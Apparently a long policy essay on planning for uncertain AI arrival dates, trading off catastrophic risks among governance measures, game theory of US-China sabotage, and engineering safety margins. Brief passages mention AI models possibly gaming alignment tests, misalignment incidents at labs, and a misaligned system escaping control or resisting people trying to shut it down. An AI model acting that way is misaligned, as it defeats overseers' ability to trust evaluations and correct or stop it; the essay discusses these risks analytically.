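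Option value is a weaker argument when work has to be done in stages, each depending on the one before. Ord's earlier article *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives the example of a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before starting the next. Some treaties may be like this, and so are movements that grow by recruiting. A hypothetical programme that needs twelve years of successive stages must start by 2026 to be ready by 2038, however much money is available in 2037.

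Focusing on late arrival has other advantages. Many people who work on AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. A government that opposes regulation now may have left office by then.

Effort can be worth more in either the early or the late world, depending on the chance of success in each. On the S-shaped curve that Shlegeris used, the value of extra effort is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of success, so it is greatest when *P* is 50%. Suppose a pessimist gives humanity a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe if AI comes early and 40% if it comes late. Effort is then about twelve times as valuable in the late world, because the early one is nearly lost. For an optimist whose figures are 60% and 98%, effort is about twelve times as valuable in the early world, because the late one is already nearly safe. (All four percentages are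 invented.) Two people who agree about when AI will arrive can therefore have good reason to prepare for different arrival dates.

### A rule for the shares

A simple rule combines probability and leverage. For each scenario *i*, let *p*ᵢ be its probability, *L*ᵢ its leverage and *x*ᵢ the effort devoted to it, out of a total budget *B*. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. The planner then wants to maximise

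Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *L*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ, subject to Σᵢ *x*ᵢ = *B*.

The value of one more unit of effort in scenario *i* is *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / *x*ᵢ. At the best division this must be the same in every scenario, because otherwise the planner could gain by moving effort from one to another. Each share is therefore proportional to probability times leverage:

*x*ᵢ / *B* = *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*L*ⱼ.

Here is an invented example.

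| Arrival | Probability | Leverage | Probability × leverage | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 43% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 36% |
| Late | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 21% |

The share of effort devoted to early arrival is more than twice its probability, but more than half of the effort still goes to later dates. This division is a hedge in Ord's sense.

If returns were constant instead, so that the hundredth million did as much good as the first, the planner should put everything into the scenario with the highest product of probability and leverage, which is early arrival. If early arrival's leverage were 2 instead of 3, its product would fall to 0.4 and the whole budget would move to the middle scenario. Under logarithmic returns, the same drop in leverage only changes the shares to 33%, 42% and 25%. In an intermediate case, where value grows with the square root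 of effort, each share is proportional to the square of the product, and the original example gives 51%, 36% and 13%.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives the reason for using logarithms. When nobody knows whether a problem will take ten researcher-years to solve or ten thousand, increasing the total work from 10 to 20 researcher-years is about as likely to produce a solution as increasing it from 1,000 to 2,000. One more researcher-year therefore matters less when many other people will also work on the problem, which is more likely if AI arrives late.

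Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the inputs, defining "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as 20 to 70 years away. Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon case, and that the later case would eventually receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these made extra work on the soon case about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on the later one. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work in future, extra work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two results, and warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the answer.

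Trevor Levin of the funder Coefficient Giving published a more recent set of weights in *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), based on when the most important decisions about AI will be made rather than when AI reaches some level of ability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put 15% of that importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Levin gives leverage of 3 to the first period, 1 to the next two and one-third to the last. Multiplying importance by leverage and rescaling to 100% gives shares of 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

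Levin applies these weights to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Without leverage, starting work at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree is slightly better. With leverage of 3 before 2029, starting work scores 90 and the degree still scores 63. Levin took the multiplier of 3 from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question, and says it may be totally wrong, but it would have to be below 1.2 for the degree to be the better choice.

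Using the same weights to divide a whole field's budget is harder to justify. Levin's leverage is high before 2029 partly because few people are working on that period. The logarithmic rule already accounts for this neglect, because a scenario that has received little effort has a small *x* and so a high return on the next unit of effort. Including neglect in *L* as well counts it twice.

The rule's shares are also targets for everyone's combined effort. Suppose the field in the invented example already devotes 60% of its effort to early arrival, 30% to the middle scenario and 10% to late arrival. Another unit of effort is then worth three times as much in the late scenario as in the early one (0.3/10 against 0.6/60), even though early arrival deserves the largest share overall. Ord can therefore urge governments to prepare more for early arrival and specialists to do more for late arrival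 without contradicting himself.

Each person doesn't have to split their effort in the same proportions as the overall portfolio. In Wiblin's summary, Ord recommends that people specialise, so that those who can achieve something now keep at it and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade take it. Somebody still has to check that their combined effort is sensibly divided between early and late arrival.

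### How fast to spend

A funder also has to decide how much to spend now and how much to save. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. The funder can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, and unspent money earns a return. The chance of a good outcome rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence accumulate.

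They concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, compared with an actual rate of at most 3%. The highest rate was for a median arrival date of 2030 and a hard safety problem. The rate was about 12% for a median of 2040 and medium difficulty. Saving for a late date while expecting an early one made sense only occasionally, for example when success was very unlikely at first but a few decades of preparation would be enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

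The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. It also largely ignores research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness. More than half of the wealth behind their estimate of available funds belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. Savings can be lost before they are used, which is another reason to spend sooner.

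In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) measured what a funder loses by being wrong about the arrival date. In the main results, a funder who was nearly certain of a median around 2039 improved the prospects of success by about 40% by switching to a median of 2027 and changing the spending plan to match. Switching in the other direction gained about 20%. When Cook assumed that safety was hard, however, the largest losses came from mistaken confidence in the early date. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in short timelines made very little difference. If that holds more widely, funders have much more to gain from avoiding near-certainty than from refining a forecast that is already broad.

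### Is it worse to prepare too little or too much?

Many people defend hedging towards early arrival by arguing that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that started early will have paid for technical staff, testing and monitoring too soon, but most of that will still be useful.

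However, money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones. Hasty regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, concentrate power in a few laboratories and hold back AI tools used for defence. Planners easily overlook these harms because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument from unequal costs, taken to extremes, could justify almost any precaution.

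Diminishing returns limit how much a government should spend on preparing for early arrival. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion, and the first $1 billion of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by 6 percentage points if AI does arrive early. That billion is worth 0.2 × 0.06 × 1,000 = $12 billion. If each further billion achieves half as much as the one before, the next four are worth $6 billion, $3 billion, $1.5 billion and $0.75 billion, so the government should spend $4 billion in total. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe would raise that to only $5 billion. These figures are invented, and returns may diminish much more slowly in reality, but a government cannot work out how much to spend from unequal costs alone.

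Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are useful on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. They put technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination in the first group, so governments should pay for these first. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short, and waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if they are long. Officials who choose either should say which timeline they are assuming and reconsider as evidence comes in. For security against dangerous capabilities, they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building testing facilities too early would do far less harm than being caught unprepared.

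This division helps a government allocate the first part of its budget but not make the hardest choices. Most measures it would take only if it expected AI within two years, such as halting large training runs, are expensive or disruptive, and it would still have to decide whether to take them after paying for more testing staff.

Preparing for an early date can also damage credibility if the date passes. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if work on early scenarios grew too large and conveyed confidence that AI was coming soon, its supporters would look silly when nothing happened and would then struggle to draw attention to the more likely case of late arrival. Ord makes the same point about naming a single year, because most people treat it as a deadline and feel free to complain once it passes. He expected some of this in 2027, because many news outlets had reported the illustrative scenario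 in *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. The danger has grown since November, because the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development.

Forecasters should publish the full range of dates, because leaving out the early ones would protect their reputations but deprive governments of a warning when it mattered most. Governments should then justify each measure by the chance that it will be needed. A minister who funds stronger security because there is a one-in-five chance of needing it by 2031 has not been proved wrong if it isn't needed by then, whereas one who told parliament that AI would arrive by 2031 will find the next request much harder to make if it doesn't.

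## What if guarding against one catastrophe makes another more likely?

Preparing for the wrong danger can be worse than preparing for the wrong date, which mostly wastes effort. A measure that makes one failure mode less likely may do harm by making another more likely.

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out the standard way to analyse this problem in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. They call the danger a measure is meant to reduce the target risk, and any danger it increases a countervailing risk. Waterworks add chlorine to drinking water to kill the microbes that cause cholera and typhoid, but the chlorine also reacts with plant matter to form compounds that may cause cancer. A "superior move" lowers both risks. For example, filtering the water before adding chlorine removes most of the plant matter and many of the microbes, though it costs more.

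Without a superior move, the planner has to weigh one danger against the other. A measure reduces expected harm if

(fall in target risk) × (harm it would do) > (rise in countervailing risk) × (harm it would do).

Suppose a measure lowers the chance of losing control of AI by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 2 (invented figures). The measure is worth taking only if the dictatorship would be less than twice as bad as losing control. People who agree on both percentages can still disagree about how bad one outcome would be compared with the other.

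They may also disagree about whose safety counts. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) applies Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons everyone shares, such as the badness of suffering, and reasons that come from a particular role or commitment. An American official has both kinds. A measure that protects Americans by shifting danger onto other countries might fulfill the official's duties but do more harm than good overall.

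Some countervailing risks arise because people react to the measure. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) gives circumvention and backlash as examples, and recommends that regulators both try to prevent such harms and prepare to cope with them.

### Four AI measures that cut both ways

Governments could merge the leading AI efforts into a single project. The merged companies would stop racing one another, and misuse would become less likely because thieves would have one well-guarded target instead of several. But the people in charge would control the strongest AI systems with no rival to check them, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power. If the project belonged to one country, other states might see it as a bid for dominance and race harder.

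*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* argues for cooperation among several states, on the grounds that it makes coordinated pauses easier and that delay lets the leading powers secure advantages that are hard to reverse. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would spread power among companies instead. It predicts that the present race will end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and its "Plan A" lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Spreading power this way is safe only if something else prevents racing. Plan A relies on an agreement between the United States and China to do that. Without the agreement, dozens of companies at the frontier would probably cut more corners than a few would.

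Openly releasing a model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour, makes power harder to monopolise. But it also lets anyone with enough computers run and alter the model, including people who want to build weapons. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was then releasing its models this way, argued in a 2024 letter that when AI is widespread, large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep small malicious groups in check. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that the risks may outweigh the benefits for highly capable models, because users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot recall weights that others have copied.

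Zuckerberg's argument is most convincing for computer security, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. It is weaker for engineered pathogens, because a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture no matter how many computers the defenders have. A developer who is unsure can also delay publishing a model's weights, since they can't be withdrawn once published.

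Slowing the leading developer allows more time to solve misalignment, but may give the lead to someone less careful. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) after a series of misalignment incidents. Several researchers and industry leaders now want AI development as a whole to slow down. But *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness* (2024), argued that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would bring a decisive military and economic advantage, and that China could still build it first. Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that faster development could even increase stability.

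The effect of a pause depends largely on the size of the lead. To use invented figures, a leader that is six months ahead and pauses for four will still be ahead when it resumes. If it pauses for ten, its rival will overtake it and the safety of the most advanced AI will depend on the rival's practices, unless the rival had been copying the leader and slows down too.

A joint slowdown comes closer to a superior move. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes Plan A as an arms control deal under which neither country has to worry that the other is cutting corners. The deal would still carry a countervailing risk, because a secret project gains more when everyone else is moving slowly.

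Strict secrecy reduces the chance that criminals or rival states will copy dangerous methods. Anthropic redacted METR's report because the evidence could speed up other developers, and this is the best argument for secrecy. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing misalignment and lets insiders gain power before anyone else knows what their systems can do.

Under Plan A's transparency rule, everyone can see nearly everything that any one AI researcher can see. Governments could then discuss any research that worried them and agree to ban it. In the September essay, Cotra argues for a narrower openness, about the evidence of risk, and points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment scores, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

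Evidence of a model's risks can be hard to separate from details of how to build it, as the redactions in METR's report show. This makes it harder to publish the evidence while protecting those details, which otherwise looks like the better option.

### Riding out the race

Some strategists try to avoid choosing between these dangers by preparing for many outcomes at once. If a country can ride out a nuclear attack and still retaliate, its enemy gains little by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these emerge.

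They reject an all-out race, because a country that believes the first to reach AGI will dominate permanently has a reason to take desperate risks. They also do not propose restricting the pace of progress. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, they also reject preventive attacks on AI infrastructure and propose an intelligence centre to monitor foreign AI and an agency to speed up the development of countermeasures.

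Preventive attacks are central to a rival proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which states would sabotage any project that came close to giving one of them a monopoly on superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with growing paranoia. MAIM would therefore reduce the risk of one country dominating the others but increase the risk of war.

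Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines promises between countries not to attack each other's AI programmes with better intelligence gathering, enough investment to avoid falling behind, and protection for society as a whole. It depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no country suddenly becomes all-powerful. According to the blog review, Rideout has the same weakness, because nuclear weapons do not improve themselves and AI might. If one country's AI improved itself fast enough, rival countries could survive the transition and still become irrelevant. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic makes this objection more serious, although faster progress at one company is still far from a monopoly.

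Resilience can make other risks worse too. Frelinger and Mueller want an AI industry that an enemy cannot easily disable, and Mazarr would hide and disperse parts of it. If a misaligned system escaped control, its own government might find hidden, dispersed data centres harder to shut down. Inspectors would also have more trouble checking whether anyone was breaking a treaty. Because Rideout does not change the pace of AI development, it gives researchers no extra time to prevent such an escape.

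In September, RAND published a broader strategy called "Freedom of Action", which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. To keep many options open, it recommends spending now on things such as tools to verify agreements, regulatory expertise, reformed security agencies and emergency plans. The options include a US-led consortium with China as a member, a verified global halt, leaving safety to markets, and building fortified settlements for survivors.

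The choice between them depends on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people and AI can coexist stably, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether anyone can gain a decisive lead, and whether controls can suppress a rival's programme. When danger is near, for instance, a treaty looks attractive if countries can agree on one, but holding others back would take coercion if they can't.

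Keeping every option open may not be possible. A country that prepares seriously to dominate its rivals gives them a reason to refuse a partnership later. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) makes the related complaint that plans written to fit many futures can hide contradictions, because nobody has worked through their trade-offs in even one. Larsen helped write a detailed scenario and so has an interest in favoring scenarios over flexible plans, but a government should still rehearse its flexible plan in several specific crises before relying on it.

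### When each side gains by sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race between the United States and China. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. In the first model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

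The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **US sabotages** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 10 by sabotaging and 8 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 2 by cooperating. Sabotaging is better by 2 points in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 4.

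Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first, and finds that each makes competition worse. Repeated play often helps people cooperate, because each can punish the other for cheating. One plausible explanation for the opposite result here is that repetition helps less when one side may win so decisively that there is no next round.

Adding shared dangers such as misuse or misalignment can create conditions for cooperation. Suppose each country that sabotages the other also causes an expected loss of *d* to both, because hurried development makes a global catastrophe more likely. Sabotage still gains the saboteur 2 points but now also loses it *d*, so cooperation is better when

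*d* > 2.

Both governments have to believe this. If the true loss is 3 but China thinks it is 1, China will sabotage while the United States cooperates. Evidence about risk that both governments trust could therefore encourage cooperation more than a promise would.

The example also suggests how Rideout might help. If stronger defences reduced the gain from sabotage from 2 points to 1, the countries would cooperate whenever *d* was above 1, so they would need less agreement about how dangerous AI is.

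### Comparing plans without a single score

A planner can compare plans without deciding how many percentage points of misuse risk to accept for a one-point cut in war risk. The table uses invented percentages to show each plan's chance of avoiding each failure over twenty years.

| Plan | Misalignment | Misuse | Seizure of power | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | 92 | 97 | 80 | 85 |
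| Strict secrecy | 88 | 95 | 78 | 82 |
| Open release | 85 | 80 | 97 | 93 |
| Slowing the leader | 96 | 91 | 92 | 84 |

The planner starts by discarding any plan that another beats in every column. The national project beats strict secrecy in all four columns, so the planner drops strict secrecy. None of the remaining three plans beats another in every column.

This step requires some confidence in the figures, but no agreement about values. Secrecy is only 2 points behind on misuse and on seizure of power. If either ranking could easily be reversed, the planner should keep both plans. A government that cannot pay for a national project may also need secrecy as a fallback.

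Next, the planner sets a floor for each failure mode and rejects any plan that falls below one, however well it does on the others. Unlike maximin, this test does not rank the plans that pass. No plan passes with every floor at 90%. The national project fails on seizure of power and war, open release fails on misalignment and misuse, and slowing the leader fails on war.

The planners could lower the minimum acceptable chance of avoiding war to 84%, which would allow slowing the leader. They would then have to say openly that they accept a 16% chance of war, and defend that choice to the people who would fight. If they had used a single weighted score, the weights would have hidden that decision.

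They could also look for a new plan. Suppose a monitored joint slowdown would score 96, 93, 91 and 92 if the treaty held, which is enough to pass every floor. If the treaty had only an 80% chance of holding, and the chance of avoiding war fell to 70% when it collapsed, the overall chance of avoiding war would be 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 70 = 87.6%, and the plan would fail. Spending money on inspection might then be better value than further improving any of the original plans.

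A plan can meet a high floor for each failure and still have a much lower chance of avoiding all of them. If the four failures were independent, a plan that only just met a 90% floor for each would avoid all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Raising that to 90% would require a floor of about 97.4% for each failure, which none of the original plans reaches in any column.

### Do "no-regret" steps exist?

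Given such conflicts, many strategists look for steps worth taking whichever future arrives. FAS's *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes how members of Congress and security experts met to discuss "no-regrets" actions against misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and loss of control. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal U.S. strategies and concludes with several no-regret steps on which to build a fuller plan.

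A ChatGPT-written summary, Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *RAND's Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describes the six strategies and their risks.

| Strategy | Aim | A main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technology leadership | Keep the best models and chips | Open models erode the lead |
| Domestic diffusion | Put AI to work across the economy | Job losses or safety failures stall adoption |
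| Global network predominance | Supply the world's AI infrastructure | Other countries resist dependence |
| Domestic safety and alignment | License models and prepare for emergencies | Innovation slows while others ignore the rules |
| Benefits for Americans | Improve jobs, health and education | Inequality and distrust |
| Benefits for the world | Help other countries to develop | Too little money, and competition from China |

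The summary's recommendations include a permanent national AI strategy centre, safety institutions with enforcement powers, investment in adoption and retraining, and infrastructure partnerships abroad. These may differ from RAND's list of no-regret steps.

A step is literally "no-regret" only if it leaves the planner at least as well off as doing nothing in every future. Almost nothing that costs money meets this standard, so "low-regret" would be a more accurate name. For example, if a government spends $2 billion on an emergency response team and no emergency happens, it would have done better to spend the money on something else.

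A more serious problem arises when a supposedly neutral step helps one side of a dispute. Protecting and dispersing data centres is sensible under Rideout but would undermine Plan A, which deliberately creates "mutually assured compute destruction" and works only if each side's computers remain vulnerable. People who want slower development see a safety regulator with enforcement powers as a reasonable precaution, while those who think delay is the main danger see it as a threat. Infrastructure partnerships may reassure allies but also convince China that the United States wants to control the world's AI.

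Similarly, using AI across the economy increases productivity but also makes people more dependent on systems they may not be able to control. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging accidents to become normal as companies add autonomous AI to systems that are already complex and closely connected. Jackson cites a survey in which only one in five firms using AI reported having a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

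Jackson's own proposal, resilience to AI accidents, is a better candidate. Suppose, with invented figures, that one country adopts advanced AI immediately and gains 100 units a year but loses 40 to accidents, while another starts two years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 15. The late starter's total net gain overtakes the early one's after 6.8 years, when 60*t* = 85(*t* − 2). Backup systems, incident reporting and trained emergency staff would therefore be useful even to a government that cared only about competition. Most of them would also help with accidents and attacks unrelated to AI.

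These steps arouse little opposition partly because they don't stop anyone from building anything, which also limits what they can do. Even if they added 2 percentage points to every figure in the comparison of plans, slowing the leader would still avoid war only 86% of the time. The national project would still fall short on seizure of power and war, and open release would still fall short on misalignment and misuse. Staff who can restore a power grid after an AI accident may also be no help against a system that is trying to stop them.

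Governments should take steps such as hiring testers and writing emergency plans, because these cost little compared with the harm they could prevent. But before this work is finished, a rival may make so much progress that governments no longer have a choice about whether to slow the leading developer.

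## How do engineers set safety margins, and when is a margin enough?

A government that hires testers and writes emergency plans still has to decide how much preparation is enough. Engineers face the same question with bridges, aircraft and power stations. They leave a safety margin, which is capacity beyond what the expected load requires, and usually express it as a safety factor:

safety factor = capacity ÷ expected load.

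A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load its designers expect. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term to an 1858 manual of mechanics, though people probably built things stronger than necessary long before that. Sometimes engineers add a fixed amount instead of multiplying, as with the minimum distance between aircraft in flight.

### Where the numbers come from

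US law requires an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times its limit load, roughly the greatest load its designers expect in service. According to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen's *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, designers in the early 1920s nominally used a factor of 2. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and made it a formal design requirement in 1934, partly because aircraft with about that much spare strength were already flying safely. Nobody derived the number from theory, and the Air Corps chose it before it began using the aluminium alloy whose properties some engineers believe determined it.

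Cables that carry people have much higher safety factors. The table's figures for airliners and building-site hoists come from the Code of Federal Regulations, in *Factor of safety* and *Material hoists, personnel hoists, and elevators* (2014) respectively. Those for passenger lifts come from the Pennsylvania Code's *34 Pa. Code § 7.56*, and those for rope-hauling machines come from guidance by LEEA, a lifting-industry trade association.

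| Use | Minimum factor |
|---|---|
| Airliner structure | 1.5 |
| Rope-hauling machine, pulling | about 3 |
| Rope-hauling machine, lifting | 5 |
| Rope-hauling machine, carrying people | 10 |
| Passenger lift cable at 50 feet per minute | 7.60 |
| Passenger lift cable at 400 feet per minute | 9.75 |
| Building-site hoist cable at 600 feet per minute | 10.70 |

The safety factors for lifts and airliners apply to different loads, so a factor five or six times as large does not make a lift five or six times as safe. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Factors of Safety for Suspension Wire Ropes*, engineers divide the ropes' combined breaking strength by the static load, which is the load when the full car is standing still. The factor therefore has to cover the extra force when the car starts and stops, whereas an aircraft's limit load already includes the forces from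 gusts and sharp manoeuvres.

Cables also wear out, so a new one needs spare strength. A rope on a building-site hoist can stay in use until six wires have broken within one full twist of the strands or the outer wires have lost a third of their diameter. For small aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special factors of safety* requires an additional factor for parts that are likely to deteriorate, vary in manufacture or have uncertain strength.

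A thicker lift cable is fairly cheap, but an aircraft has to carry any extra metal on every flight. Zipay and colleagues use data on aluminium aircraft from 1930 to 1950 to estimate how much weight a lower safety factor would save. They also describe a simple model of the danger, in which loads follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero, and the structure breaks at exactly its design strength. The last column below applies that model to an aircraft whose limit load is three standard deviations from the average load. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.

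| Safety factor | Structural weight | Chance that a load exceeds the strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | baseline | 3.4 in a million |
| 1.4 | 4% lower | 13 in a million |
| 1.25 | 10.5% lower | 88 in a million |

NASA accepts a safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft to save weight. Engineers first chose that figure for the booster of the X-20, a planned military spaceplane, and paired it with a separate factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. Later programmes kept only the 1.4, and NASA compensated with other precautions, such as updating the flight software on launch day to keep the loads down.

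### What a margin covers

Suppose the load on a beam averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, and the strength of such beams averages 150 with a standard deviation of 15 (invented figures). The safety factor is 1.5. If load and strength are independent and both follow normal distributions, so does the difference between them. Its average is 150 − 100 = 50, and its standard deviation is

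√(10² + 15²) ≈ 18.

The beam fails when the difference is below zero, which is 50 ÷ 18, or about 2.8, standard deviations below its average. That happens about 0.3% of the time. The table compares this beam with a stronger one and shows what happens to both if the load varies more than the designer thought.

| Average strength (standard deviation) | Standard deviation of load | Safety factor | Chance of failure |
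|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (15) | 10 | 1.5 | 0.3% |
| 200 (20) | 10 | 2 | 4 in a million |
| 150 (15) | 30 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 200 (20) | 30 | 2 | 0.3% |

A margin protects only against the uncertainty it was sized for. Raising the safety factor from 1.5 to 2 makes failure about 700 times less likely if the load's standard deviation is 10. If the standard deviation is actually 30, the stronger beam fails as often as the designer expected the weaker one to. Its safety factor is still 2, because the average load hasn't changed.

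Designers can also size a safety margin for the wrong load. A European standard defines a lift rope's safety factor using the force in the rope when the full car is at the lowest landing. *On the Safety Factor of Suspension Ropes* (Shen, Shen and colleagues) describes a layout in which the angle of the ropes changes as the car moves, so the force can be greater at another floor. Such a lift could comply with the standard's definition even though its true safety factor was below the standard's minimum.

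Engineers disagree about whether margins are also meant to cover unknown dangers. Hansson says safety factors compensate for higher loads than expected, weaker materials, imperfect theories of how things fail, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Zipay and colleagues reject much of this list for aerospace. They say the factor covers loads above the limit, the bending these loads cause, and small variations in the thickness of parts. They say it is not meant to excuse faulty analysis, weak materials or bad workmanship, and that it would save a badly built aircraft only by luck.

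Their rule is better for a designer, because anyone who relies on the margin to cover a mistake has less of it left for a storm. But Hansson is right that spare strength can help whatever the cause of the trouble. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine and, after a series of crew errors, fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The aircraft survived forces of up to five times gravity.

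Spare strength protects against an unknown cause of failure only if that cause raises the load or weakens the structure, and only if the effect is smaller than the margin. In 1991 a thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft after landing, deployed in mid-air on a Lauda Air Boeing 767. The aircraft broke up and all 223 people on board died. A lock that keeps the reverser shut is more sensible protection than an airframe strong enough to survive its opening. Margins are also hard to define when nobody can say what the load is, which may be true of AI.

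### The events a plant must withstand

The designers of a nuclear power station have to decide which events to provide margins for. These events make up the design basis, which the plant must withstand without a serious release of radioactive material. They typically include a burst cooling pipe, loss of grid power, and an earthquake and a flood of specified severity.

Engineers list events that could start an accident and estimate how often each would happen. They group similar events and design for the worst in each group, usually assuming that one of the safety systems is already out of order. They leave out events rarer than a chosen cut-off, which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has set at about 1 in 100,000 a year for faults inside the plant and 1 in 10,000 a year for natural hazards. ONR is revising the principles that contain these figures, and nuclear-news' *Nuclear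 industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected publication date.

A plant that operates for 60 years has about a 0.6% chance of a flood worse than the 1-in-10,000-year flood. For 100 such plants on independent sites, the chance that at least one has such a flood is about 45%. Both figures assume that the size of the 1-in-10,000-year flood is estimated correctly, although few places have flood records longer than a couple of centuries.

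Engineers therefore need to give some attention to events beyond the design basis too. They look for "cliff edges", where a slightly worse event would have much worse results. For example, water 10 centimetres below the top of a sea wall does no damage, but water 10 centimetres above it may flood every generator behind the wall. Engineers may raise the wall, move the generators or keep portable pumps on higher ground, and they also plan for evacuation. The standards for these measures are usually less demanding than those for the design basis. Some plants had too few of these measures when a tsunami beyond the design basis struck Fukushima in 2011.

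The *Titanic* had the same weakness. Hansson explains that its hull had sixteen watertight compartments and could float with four of them flooded. Because people believed the ship was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. The iceberg flooded more than four compartments, and about 1,500 people died.

### Safety factors or probabilities?

Supporters of probabilistic design prefer to set a maximum chance of failure instead of a safety factor. They can point out that the same factor can correspond to very different failure rates. In the beam example, a factor of 1.5 gave a failure rate of about 1 in 360. If both standard deviations were half as large, the factor would still be 1.5 but the rate would be about 1 in 70 million. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* therefore argues that no single value of the factor has any engineering significance, and that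 the probability of failure should replace it.

The method can also allow for some doubt about the analysis itself. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Design* lists model error among the things engineers can account for, along with imprecise measurements and natural variation.

Hansson's main objection is that engineers have the least evidence about the tails of a distribution, where failures happen. They rarely have enough data to tell which distribution a material's strength follows, and the choice has little effect near the average but a large one in the tails. The same is true of loads. Suppose a load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. It exceeds 110 about 16% of the time whether it follows a normal distribution or a lognormal one, which has a longer upper tail. But the chance that it exceeds 150 is about 0.3 in a million under the normal distribution and 19 in a million under the lognormal,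 a nearly 70-fold difference.

Hansson also doubts that a calculation can be corrected for the possibility that it is wrong. A risk analysis might show that a ship is almost unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would include them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong.

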